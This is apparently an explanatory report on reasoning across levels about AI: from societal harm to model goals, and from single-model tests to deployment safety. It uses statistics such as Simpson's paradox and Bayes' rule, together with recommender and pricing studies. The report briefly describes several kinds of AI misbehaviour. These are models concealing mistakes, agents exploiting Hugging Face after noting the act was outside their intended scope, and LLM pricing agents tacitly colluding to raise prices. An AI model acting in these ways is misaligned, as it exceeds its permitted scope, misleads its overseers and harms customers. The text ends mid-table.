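# Two Faulty Inferences about AI: From Societal Harm to Model Goals, and from Model Tests to Safe Deployment

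## Two inferences and the levels they connect

People assess artificial intelligence at different levels. Some test a single trained system, some watch several AI systems interact, and some study how a whole society's use of AI affects prices, policing or public debate. They often draw conclusions about one level from findings at another, and two such inferences are tempting but unsound as they stand. In the inference from harm to goals, people conclude from a harmful social pattern in the use of AI that the AI system has a bad goal. In the inference from tests to safety, they conclude from a system's good test results that deploying it is safe.

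Predictive policing gives an example of the inference from harm to goals. A police force uses software to forecast where crime will occur and sends its patrols there. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) showing that such software can fall into a runaway loop, in which more police in an area record more crime there, and the new records draw still more police. Suppose that two districts have the same crime rate, that a patrol records one offence a day wherever it goes, and that the records happen to start at 11 offences in the north and 10 in the south. Software that sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime will choose the north every day, and after 30 days the records will stand at 41 and 10. The rule contains nothing about the north or its residents, and if the starting figures had been reversed,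 the patrols would have gone south. A northern resident who saw only the patrols might well conclude, wrongly, that the software was meant to target her district.

The inference from tests to safety can fail when AI agents (running copies of a language model) talk to one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such agents, without a central coordinator, settled on shared conventions and developed a collective bias that individual agents did not show in isolation. A tester who had questioned each agent separately would have found no such bias, and would have been wrong to predict that the population would be unbiased.

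### Four levels

Both examples involve a change of level. Four levels are enough to keep track of most arguments about AI and its effects.

| Level | What it consists of | What people measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained AI system with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets), apart from any particular use | Accuracy, share of harmful requests refused, bias in answers to single questions |
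| Agent in its setting | A running copy of a model with a role, instructions, memory and tools | Tasks completed, actions outside the permitted scope, mistakes concealed |
| Group of agents | Several agents that respond to one another's output | Conformity, collusion, the spread of a false claim |
| Society | People, firms and public bodies, together with the AI they use | Prices, crime records, variety of published writing |

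Nobody can test a model's weights alone, because every test runs the model on some input. A single-model evaluation uses a simple setting, usually one conversation or task with no other agents. Deployment, the use of a model in the world, involves the full setting, including users, tools, institutions and an operator (the company or person who puts the model to use and sets its task).

Pierucci and colleagues divide the levels slightly differently. They separate the interaction of agents into local rules, the configuration of groups and networks, and the dynamics of whole populations. They also place sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at the level of the single agent together with its environment and tools, because they argue that some risky behaviour arises from the interaction between the agent and that setting. If they are right, even the small inference from a model to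 an agent in use needs some justification.

Some properties exist at only one level. A market has a price level, for example, but a model does not. Collusion requires at least two parties, so testing one agent alone cannot reveal it, though it may reveal a readiness to collude.

### The inferences written out

Written as an argument, the inference from harm to goals looks like this:

1. The use of a model goes together with an aggregate harm, that is, a harm measured over a population or a society.
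2. *Missing premise:* such a harm occurs only where the model has a bad goal.
3. Therefore the model has a bad goal.

People who reason this way seldom state the second line, and the policing case refutes it. It may still be true that the harm is more probable if the model has a bad goal than if it does not, but this weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion. How strongly the harm suggests a bad goal depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the harm with a bad goal divided by its probability without one. If ordinary feedback or commercial pressure would have produced the same pattern anyway, this ratio is close to one and the harm is almost no evidence about the model's goals.

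The inference from tests to safety has a gap in the same place:

1. The model behaved well in single-model evaluations.
2. *Missing premise:* anything that could make the deployment unsafe would have appeared as bad behaviour in those evaluations.
3. Therefore deploying the model is safe.

This missing premise combines two assumptions. The first is that the model will behave in use as it did under test. The second is that a deployment is safe whenever its model behaves well, which can be false even if the tests were perfect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on engineering to dispute the second assumption. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book, which argued that the car industry framed safety problems in ways that drew attention away from the design of its vehicles. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a classifier tells two classes apart.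 The paper argues that a more reliable component does not guarantee a safer system, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes may only make automated surveillance more effective. Controls outside a model can also guard against its failures, so a poor test result does not prove a deployment unsafe. Großmann makes a related claim about society at large, that aligning individual models is not enough to make it safe.

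Both missing premises rest on the assumption that aggregate harm occurs only where a model has a bad goal. This implies that a model without a bad goal leads to no aggregate harm. If good test results also rule out a bad goal, then a model with good test results leads to no aggregate harm. Someone who blames the model for every social harm has therefore already accepted much of the case for trusting a model that passes its tests. A single clear example of aggregate harm without a bad goal counts against both positions.

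### What it means for a model to have a goal

In this report, a model has a goal when it steers towards an outcome across varied situations and adjusts its actions when obstacles appear. The goal is bad when it conflicts with what the developer or operator intended, provided they had settled on that intention before anyone knew the result.

Philosophers dispute whether language models can have goals at all. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) sets out a permissive standard called interpretationism, on which a thing has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The paper argues that language models meet this standard in at least one respect, because when a model uses a new name to refer to something, its behaviour is easier to explain by intentions than by its implementation. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence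 that the model has intentions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats a further condition as central, whether models have robust dispositions to perform actions, and acknowledges a rich debate over whether they have the kind of desires people use to make complex plans.

The definition of a goal given above borrows from both. It is based on behaviour rather than consciousness, but the behaviour must persist when circumstances change. That requirement matters most, because almost any single output looks purposeful to someone who picks the purpose afterwards.

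Suppose a shopping assistant keeps recommending one brand of kettle. It may simply have a tendency to name that brand because the brand appeared often in the model's training text. If the shop stops selling the brand, the assistant names another and makes no attempt to get the old one back. Or the assistant may have misread a table and taken the brand for the cheapest, an error that a correct table would fix. It may also be following an instruction from a shop that wants to clear its stock, in which case the recommendations stop once the shop deletes the instruction. An assistant with the goal of selling that brand would keep recommending it even with the right prices and no instruction, in other shops as well as this one. If the brand sold out, the assistant would look for another way to sell it, perhaps by advising customers to wait or by leaving rival kettles off the list.

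All four cases could produce the same sales figures. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to change something (the stock, the table or the instruction) and see whether the assistant compensates.

The levels are sometimes hard to separate. If an operator tells an agent to maximise sales, the agent may pursue that aim ingeniously. The aim then belongs to the agent in that role, and it counts as a goal of the model only if copies with other roles and instructions pursue it too. The aim does not conflict with what the operator wanted, even if customers lose a lot by it, so whether to call the agent "misaligned" depends on how the word is defined.

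### Two uses of "misaligned"

In one use of the term, a system is misaligned when it departs from a target that someone fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, uses the term this way. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI counts as misalignment any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Its first reports covered models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. These behaviours count as misalignment whether or not they harm anyone. Großmann gives a more serious case from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended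 scope", observed that its peers were doing it, and continued, so the departure was clear before anyone had assessed the damage.

Even so, a departure in behaviour does not by itself mean that a model has a bad goal. A model that conceals a mistake in one session may show no sign of pursuing concealment in the next thousand.

Anyone who uses the word this way must also say what the target is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values. A system can meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and it books one that lands at three in the morning, two hours from the right city. The assistant has followed the instruction but has not done what the traveller intended.

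In the broader use of the term, a system is misaligned because of the harm it produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation between the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them over another. A technology that profits its developer while undermining valuable institutions would be misaligned in this sense. The economic paper *Aligned with Whom?* similarly distinguishes direct alignment, which depends on whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also depends on the harm the system does to others.

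Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that outcomes alone are not enough to infer misalignment. He begins with the vagueness of intention, which nobody can observe directly and which may mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the intention before the outcome is known, almost any harm can be called "unintended". Misalignment then explains every failure, and no observation could count against it. An aligned system may also cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none.

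Großmann's example of hindsight is an imaginary AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, its behaviour looks aligned. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm to society, a criterion based only on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it has changed. The criterion also sets no time for making this judgement, so further good or bad effects could reverse it again. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, where a court judges an action by what was knowable at the time, not simply by whether it turned out badly.

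The argument is sound, but it applies only to inferences from an outcome alone. An outcome can still be evidence of a bad goal if it would be unlikely under the other explanations. Großmann's remedy is to fix the target first, but he himself stresses that people disagree about the target and that AI may change the values by which they later judge it. A behaviour specification, a developer's published statement of how its model should behave, partly addresses this problem because it records a target at a known date, though that target may be a poor one.

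If "misaligned" is used broadly to mean "produces harmful outcomes", then a system that produces harmful outcomes is misaligned by definition, whether or not it has harmful goals. The mistake comes when someone then takes "misaligned" in the narrower sense, as a claim about the model's goals, and tries to correct those goals. In the policing case that effort would be wasted, because the software has no goals to correct. The police force would do better to change which records feed back into the forecast.

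There is still a good case for the broader use. As an example of it, Großmann cites Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's 2025 paper on alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In a talk also called *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) objected that both familiar targets, human intentions and the trio of helpful, honest and harmless, neglect the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. He proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead. His objection has force. If alignment is defined only by the operator's wishes, the sales agent that fleeces customers exactly as its operator wished is perfectly aligned, and the customers, who had no say in its instructions, cannot call it misaligned.

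This view is also closer to Großmann's than it first appears. A fair process can settle its principles before a system goes into use, and a harm that breaches them then departs from a target fixed in advance. Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Even someone who fully accepts the proposal cannot infer from a social harm that the system has a bad goal. The finding that a system favours its developer to society's detriment describes a relation between parties, and the fault may lie in what the developer chose to build or sell.

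Social scientists have names for the general errors behind both inferences. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups alone, and the atomistic fallacy is drawing conclusions about groups from data on individuals alone. Both are statistical errors in any field, since data on groups and data on their members can even show opposite trends. The inference from tests to safety closely matches the atomistic fallacy. The inference from harm to goals resembles the ecological fallacy because it moves from a group to one of its parts, but it also infers an aim from an effect.

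## The statistics of reasoning between groups and their members

Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often wanted to know how individuals behaved but had data only for areas. They correlated the percentages for areas and treated the result as a fact about individuals. Studies of voting, delinquency and birth rates did this, usually without mentioning it. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson tested whether this works by using census data on both areas and individuals.

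### Literacy in the 1930 census

Robinson used the 1930 United States census to calculate how illiteracy among people aged ten and over correlated with race and with foreign birth. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) He calculated each correlation for individuals, for the percentages in the 48 states, and for the percentages in the Census Bureau's nine groups of states.

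| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is positive among individuals but negative among states. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. A researcher with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives, when they were about three times as likely to be illiterate. The correlations differ because immigrants had mostly settled in states where the natives were well schooled, and even with the immigrants included, those states had less illiteracy than the South.

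For race, the correlation has the same sign across states as across individuals, but it is much stronger across states, and stronger still when the states are merged into nine divisions. Averaging over a large area removes most of the differences between the people in it, so the data points fall closer to a line. The size of a group-level correlation therefore depends partly on where the borders are drawn. An economist who correlates AI use with prices across 200 narrow industries may find a much stronger relation after merging them into ten broad ones, even though no firm has changed its behaviour.

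### Splitting a covariance

The covariance of two quantities is calculated by multiplying each person's difference from the average on one by their difference from the average on the other, then averaging the products. It is positive if people who are high on one quantity tend to be high on the other. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1, so the two always have the same sign.

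When people belong to groups, the total covariance is the sum of two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | G)] + Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G])

Here E means an average and G is the group a person belongs to. The within-group part, E[Cov(X, Y | G)], is the average covariance among members of the same group. The between-group part is the covariance of the group averages, weighted by group size.

Suppose two firms have two employees each, and let X be the hours a day that an employee uses an AI assistant and Y the number of errors the employee makes in a week. The values of (X, Y) are (1, 3) and (3, 1) in the first firm, and (5, 7) and (7, 5) in the second. Within each firm, the heavier user makes fewer errors, and the covariance is −1. The firms' averages are (2, 2) and (6, 6), so the firm that uses the assistant more also has more errors, perhaps because it takes on harder work. The between-firm covariance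 is +4, which makes the total covariance +3. The corresponding correlations are −1 within firms, +1 between firms and +0.6 overall. A consultant who saw only the firms' averages might recommend less use of the assistant, even though the heavier user in each firm makes fewer errors.

Robinson's own equation is this split rewritten for correlations. If r is the correlation among individuals, r_e the one between groups and r_w the one within groups, then

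r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

where η_X and η_Y measure how strongly each quantity clusters by group, from 0 (every group has the same average) to 1 (all members of a group are alike). For the two firms η_X² and η_Y² are both 0.8, and the equation gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, as it should.

Group averages contain information about r_e but none about r_w. Robinson showed that the group correlation equals the individual one only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population, and he thought that all the available evidence was against this. In the census, the total covariance of foreign birth and illiteracy was positive and the part between areas was negative, so the part within areas must have been positive and larger in magnitude, which means that immigrants were, on the whole, more often illiterate than their native neighbours.

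Two variables can be almost perfectly correlated across group averages even when they are unrelated among the groups' members. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county-level data to explain infant mortality, gives a small invented dataset in which the correlation is 0.998 across group averages and −0.07 across individuals.

### Admissions at Berkeley

Similar arithmetic can create an appearance of bias. 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Each department chose its own students, so if the people choosing them preferred men, that should show up within departments. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which draws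 on a 1975 article in *Science* by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, lists the six largest departments.

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

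Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and trailed by three or four percentage points in the other two. Yet they trailed by fifteen points over all six combined, because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted if both had applied to the six departments in the same proportions and each sex had kept its own admission rate in each department.

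Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and the covariance split accounts for it. In these six departments the covariance between being a woman and being admitted is about −0.034, made up of roughly −0.037 between departments and +0.003 within them. (People who retell the story often add that the figures led to a lawsuit against Berkeley. The author of *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) went looking for the court's opinion and found that there had been no such case.)

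A model can look bad for the same reason. Suppose half of a company's hard complaints and a tenth of its easy ones end badly, no matter who handles them. If three quarters of the model's complaints are hard but only a quarter of the staff's are, the model will fail 40% of the time and the staff 20%, although they do equally well on each kind of complaint.

The Berkeley department figures count only against the claim that the admitting departments generally favoured men. Women still had a lower chance of admission overall, and the cause might have been unfair in some other way, for instance in how the university divided places among departments or in what schools had encouraged girls to study. Comparing within categories is also safe only if the decision under suspicion did not shape the categories. If the model in the complaints example had itself decided which complaints to label "hard",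 it might have handled easy complaints badly and then labelled them hard, and a comparison within each label would hide the fault.

### What totals can still prove

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that group totals put limits on the behaviour of individuals, though they rarely determine it exactly. Their method needs no assumption about how people behave, because it uses only the fact that every rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

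Suppose that an agency has 100 cases. A model handles 60 of them, people handle the other 40, and 30 of the 100 end in harm. From these totals alone, we can conclude only that the model's harm rate is between 0 and 50%. It would be 0 if people handled all 30 harmful cases, and 50% if the model handled all 30.

Now let 70% of all cases end in harm. People handled only 40 cases, so even if every one of those went wrong, at least 30 of the 70 harmful cases belong to the model. Its harm rate is at least 50%. In general, if the model handles a share s of the cases and a share H of all cases end in harm, the model's own rate h satisfies

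max(0, (H − (1 − s)) / s) ≤ h ≤ min(1, H / s)

The limits are tightest for the group that accounts for most of the cases. In Robinson's 1930 figures for New England, 6,702,000 people were aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. From those totals alone, the illiteracy rate could have been anything from 0 to 100% among Black residents, but had to be between 2.5% and 3.7% among white residents. The true rates were 5.3% for Black residents and 3.6% for white residents.

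Totals for smaller groups can narrow the limits considerably. Suppose the agency with 30% harm has two offices with 100 cases each. In the northern office the model handles 90 cases and 50 cases end in harm, while in the southern office it handles 30 and 10 end in harm. The agency's totals are unchanged, with 60% of cases going to the model and 30% ending in harm. But people handled only 10 cases in the north, so the model handled at least 40 of the harmful cases there. Over both offices, the model has between 40 and 60 harmful cases out of 120, a rate between 33% and 50%. Investigators should therefore ask for totals by office, week or type of case if they can get them, even when individual records are unavailable.

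Statisticians have also tried to learn more from the same totals by adding assumptions. The standard regression method produces a single estimate by assuming that people of a given kind behave alike wherever they live. The census shows that this assumption can fail badly, since the literacy of natives varied with the share of immigrants around them. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* instead allows individual rates to vary linearly with the make-up of the area, and derives limits rather than a single estimate. Its test on 8,430 datasets with known individual data matters more than the formula, because an assumption about unobserved individuals is worth little until someone has checked its results against such data.

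A harm rate of at least 50% among the cases the model handled would be serious, but those cases might have gone just as badly if people had handled them. Even if the model caused the harm, we could not tell from the rate alone whether the cause was a bad goal or bad data.

### From a pattern of harm to the probability of a bad goal

To get from a pattern of harm to a probability that the model has a bad goal, an investigator needs Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

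odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before seeing the harm, an investigator puts the probability that a model has a bad goal at 5%. The pattern of harm is 90% likely if the model has a bad goal and 60% likely if it doesn't, because ordinary market pressure often produces the same pattern. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/60, or 1.5, and seeing the pattern raises the probability of a bad goal from 5% to about 7%. Among 1,000 such models, 45 of the 50 with a bad goal would show the pattern, as would 570 of the 950 without one, and 45 out of 615 is about 7%.

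Other evidence might be 90% likely if the model has a bad goal and only 5% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 19 and the probability to about 49%. Both kinds of evidence are equally likely if the model has a bad goal, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each is without one. People who argue from harm to goals tend to stop once they find that a bad goal would explain the harm, without asking how likely the harm would be otherwise.

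In the first case, the investigator would have learned more from the absence of the pattern than from its presence. The pattern is absent 10% of the time in models with a bad goal and 40% of the time in models without one, so its absence divides the odds of a bad goal by four and lowers the probability from 5% to just over 1%.

The starting figure of 5% is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. With the stronger evidence, someone who began at 1% would end at about 15%, and someone who began at 20% would end at about 82%. They would still disagree, but the rule lets them separate disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about the starting figure.

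Many reports of the same harm may together still be weak evidence that a model has a bad goal. Suppose that ten cities report the same rise in rents after landlords adopt the same pricing model, and that each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ten ratios gives about 58, which would raise the probability of a bad goal from 5% to 75%. But multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given whether the model has a bad goal. If a national housing shortage caused all ten rises, the first report makes the others nearly certain, so they add hardly anything.

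### From members to the group

The inference from tests to safety goes in the opposite direction, from data on individuals to a conclusion about a whole deployment. A standard example from epidemiology shows why this can fail. Within a country, richer people may have less heart disease than poorer people, but countries do not necessarily have less heart disease as they grow richer, since national wealth may bring cars, desk jobs and a different diet to everyone. This error is called the atomistic fallacy, and *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for researchers who study how organisations adopt new practices, gives it the same weight as the ecological fallacy.

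In *Bringing context back into epidemiology*, Diez-Roux (1998) traced the problem to a habit of explaining the distribution of disease in populations entirely by the characteristics of individuals. She argued that researchers also need variables that describe the group. Some of these, such as average income, summarise the members. Others, such as a law or population density, are not properties of any single person, so data on individuals considered separately will not contain them.

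A deployment of AI agents can fail because of such a variable even when every agent behaves exactly as it did under test. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents completes its task correctly while using 1% of a shared database's capacity. Each agent rightly passes its test, because 1% is a modest amount, but together they need ten times the capacity that exists. The first hundred could run without trouble, and the next one would overload the system, though it uses no more than the others. The test results for single agents were incomplete, and predicting the failure would have required combining them with the number of agents and the size of the shared resource.

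Timing can matter as much as the number of agents. If each agent needs its 1% for only one hour a day and the hours are spread evenly, about 42 agents run at any moment and use 42% of the capacity. If all the agents start at nine in the morning, demand is again ten times the supply. Copies of one model with the same instructions may well choose the same hour, since the same reasons for choosing it apply to every copy.

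The agents in these examples do not respond to one another. When agents do interact, the behaviour seen in isolation may no longer be what matters, as in the experiments where groups of agents developed a bias that the individuals lacked.

### When individual results do add up

Multiplying an individual result by the number of cases often gives the correct total. Suppose a model translates appointment letters for a hospital and, in a large test, gets the date wrong in one letter out of 1,000. If the hospital sends 50,000 letters a year and each wrong date causes one patient to make a wasted journey, it can expect about 50 wasted journeys a year. The multiplication works here because the harm is additive, the cases do not interact, and the letters in use resemble those in the test.

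Harm is additive when each further error does the same amount of damage. Wasted journeys are roughly additive. But if the wrong dates all send patients to the same clinic on the same morning, the queue may also delay people whose letters were correct, making the total harm greater than the sum of what each mistake would do alone. The shared database is an extreme case because demand does no damage until it reaches a threshold, and then it stops everyone's work.

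Cases do not interact when the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. They would interact if the hospital fed finished translations back to the model as examples, because one wrong date could then spread to later letters. The requirement of similar conditions would fail if the test letters were all in plain English and the real ones were full of doctors' abbreviations. Even under ideal conditions, how well a test can support a rate for rare errors also depends on the sample.

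These conditions justify a prediction of average harm, but predicting how widely the harm might vary requires a separate assumption. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is ten whether or not the agents fail independently. If they fail independently, the chance that 30 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all share one flaw that a particular input triggers, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together and a 99% chance that none does. A hospital running these agents could easily cope with ten failures but might have to close if all 1,000 failed. Tests of single agents would give the same failure rate in both situations, so the hospital needs other evidence of whether failures tend to coincide.

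### Group effects that individual data miss

Robinson's paper led many researchers to distrust group data altogether. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the resulting belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth than associations among groups. Schwartz (1994), in *The fallacy of the ecological fallacy*, had already objected that the difficulties of reasoning across levels are ordinary problems of validity and not unique to group-level studies.

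The fullest reply came from the same census that Robinson had used. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, fitted a multilevel model, a statistical method that estimates the effects of individual and group characteristics together. Diez-Roux (2000), in *Multilevel Analysis in Public Health Research*, sets out the method in general form. Leaving aside refinements, the outcome for person i in group j is

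Y_ij = a + b·I_ij + c·C_j + U_j + e_ij

where I_ij is a characteristic of the person, C_j a characteristic of the group, U_j whatever else is peculiar to that group, and e_ij whatever else is peculiar to that person. If c differs from zero, people with the same individual characteristics have different outcomes in different kinds of group.

In the study by Subramanian and his co-authors, Y was illiteracy (measured as log odds, the logarithm of the odds of being illiterate), I was race and birthplace, and C was whether a state had Jim Crow education laws, which segregated its schools by race. Illiteracy differed substantially between states even after adjusting for residents' race and birthplace. It was higher among both white and Black residents of states with these laws, though the association was stronger for Black residents. The association between race or birthplace and illiteracy also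 weakened considerably once the model accounted for the states, which showed that part of it reflected where people lived.

The states with segregated schools were also poorer than most, so the estimate may include some effects of poverty. But the case still shows why individual data can miss a group effect. Because everyone in a state lived under the same school laws, even a study of a million Mississippi residents that compared rich with poor and Black with white could not have compared people under segregation with people outside it.

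Subramanian did not dispute Robinson's arithmetic, which he called "flawless" in an article from Harvard Medical School about the new analysis. The article also reports an example from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh that shows why both group and individual data are needed. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a larger share of the vote in regions with more Black residents. Concluding that Black voters favoured him would have been an ecological fallacy, since surveys showed that they were less likely to vote for him. But white voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace where more Black people lived, which a national table of votes by race would not have shown.

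Diez-Roux notes that the power to detect group effects depends strongly on the number of groups, and that failing to find such effects with few groups is no reason to ignore them. A company that runs 1,000 AI agents in one shared workspace for a month has a large sample of agents but a sample of only one workspace. To learn what effect the workspace has, it would have to compare several workspaces that differ in their number of agents, rules or shared capacity.

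## How AI can harm a society when no model has a bad goal

Harm to a society can have many explanations besides a model's bad goal, and five come up repeatedly in disputes about AI. The system may be doing what its operator wanted, or several profit-seeking agents may be reacting to one another. People may be directing behaviour that looks like the system's own. Acts that are harmless individually may add up to harm, or the system may be making errors that don't favour any particular outcome. Changing the objective or the number of users will often show whether one of these explains the harm.

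### A recommender that does what its operator wanted

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a user sees next, usually by predicting which ones the user will click, watch or share. *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023) covered about 500 studies and found that digital media use often goes together with political polarisation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered an explanation in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a system rewarded for clicks learns what users like but also learns to change them so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

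People who repeat this argument often conflate three claims: that feeds are correlated with polarisation, that feeds cause it, and that the algorithm aims to make users polarised or predictable. Surveys can establish the correlation, but showing causation takes an experiment. Showing that the algorithm has this aim takes further evidence, because a system can change people without aiming to.

The largest experiments on whether social media feeds cause polarisation took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023) enrolled more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation did not measurably change.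 Nyhan and colleagues (*Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, 2023) cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results are evidence against a large effect within three months, but they don't rule out a slower one. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that these left less misinformation than usual in the ordinary feed used for comparison.

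Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign. Ten days of seeing fewer posts that attacked opponents or democratic norms made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of these posts made people feel cooler by about the same amount.

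In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who left it did not shift back. Neither move changed hostility between the parties. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. If that is right, the Facebook experiments could have missed a similar effect, since they only tested what happens when people leave a feed they have used for years.

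So feeds can change political attitudes, but the evidence that ordinary ranking makes people more hostile to their opponents is still weak. None of these experiments tested whether an algorithm aims to cause such changes. A system that ranks posts by how likely the user is to click next has no step that trades a click today for a more predictable user next month. It will still favour angry posts if they get more clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified posts hostile to political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

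Russell's mechanism is more plausible for a system that is rewarded for a user's total clicks over weeks or months. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) showed in simulations that such a system can learn to shift its users' preferences. To find out whether a real recommender does this, its operator could look for recommendations that reduce clicks at first and increase them only after the user's preferences have shifted.

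The operator could also change the objective, for instance by ranking posts by how users rate them. If the old objective was the only cause, the divisive posts should become less common and stay that way. A recommender with a goal of making users predictable would find another way to do that under the new ranking.

### Pricing agents that react to one another

If prices rise after sellers let AI agents set them, customers may well suspect that the agents are conspiring against them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested what agents do when nobody asks them to conspire. Two agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. They could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the rival was software.

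The instructions made the user's long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY". One version repeated that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged aggressive experiments and mentioned that setting a price below the competitor's usually leads to more sales.

Each unit cost 1 to produce. If both firms charged 1.47, neither could have gained in a single round by changing only its own price, so 1.47 is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive benchmark under both sets of instructions.

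*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model and found a weaker effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in one market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Study | Sellers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-4 agents, profit repeated | Profits close to a monopoly's; some prices above 1.92 |
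| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-4 agents, undercutting mentioned | Average price 1.69 |
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-5.2 agents, profit repeated | Average price 1.79 |
| Garra | Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, profit repeated | Above the competitive price in 76% of runs |
| Garra | Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, undercutting mentioned | Above the competitive price in 29% of runs; average below it |
| Lee | Four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents | 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring |
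| Lee | Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents | 72% of that extra profit |
| Lee | Four DeepSeek Flash agents | 24% of that extra profit |
| Lee | Four GPT-5 nano agents | None of it; prices drifted above the monopoly level |

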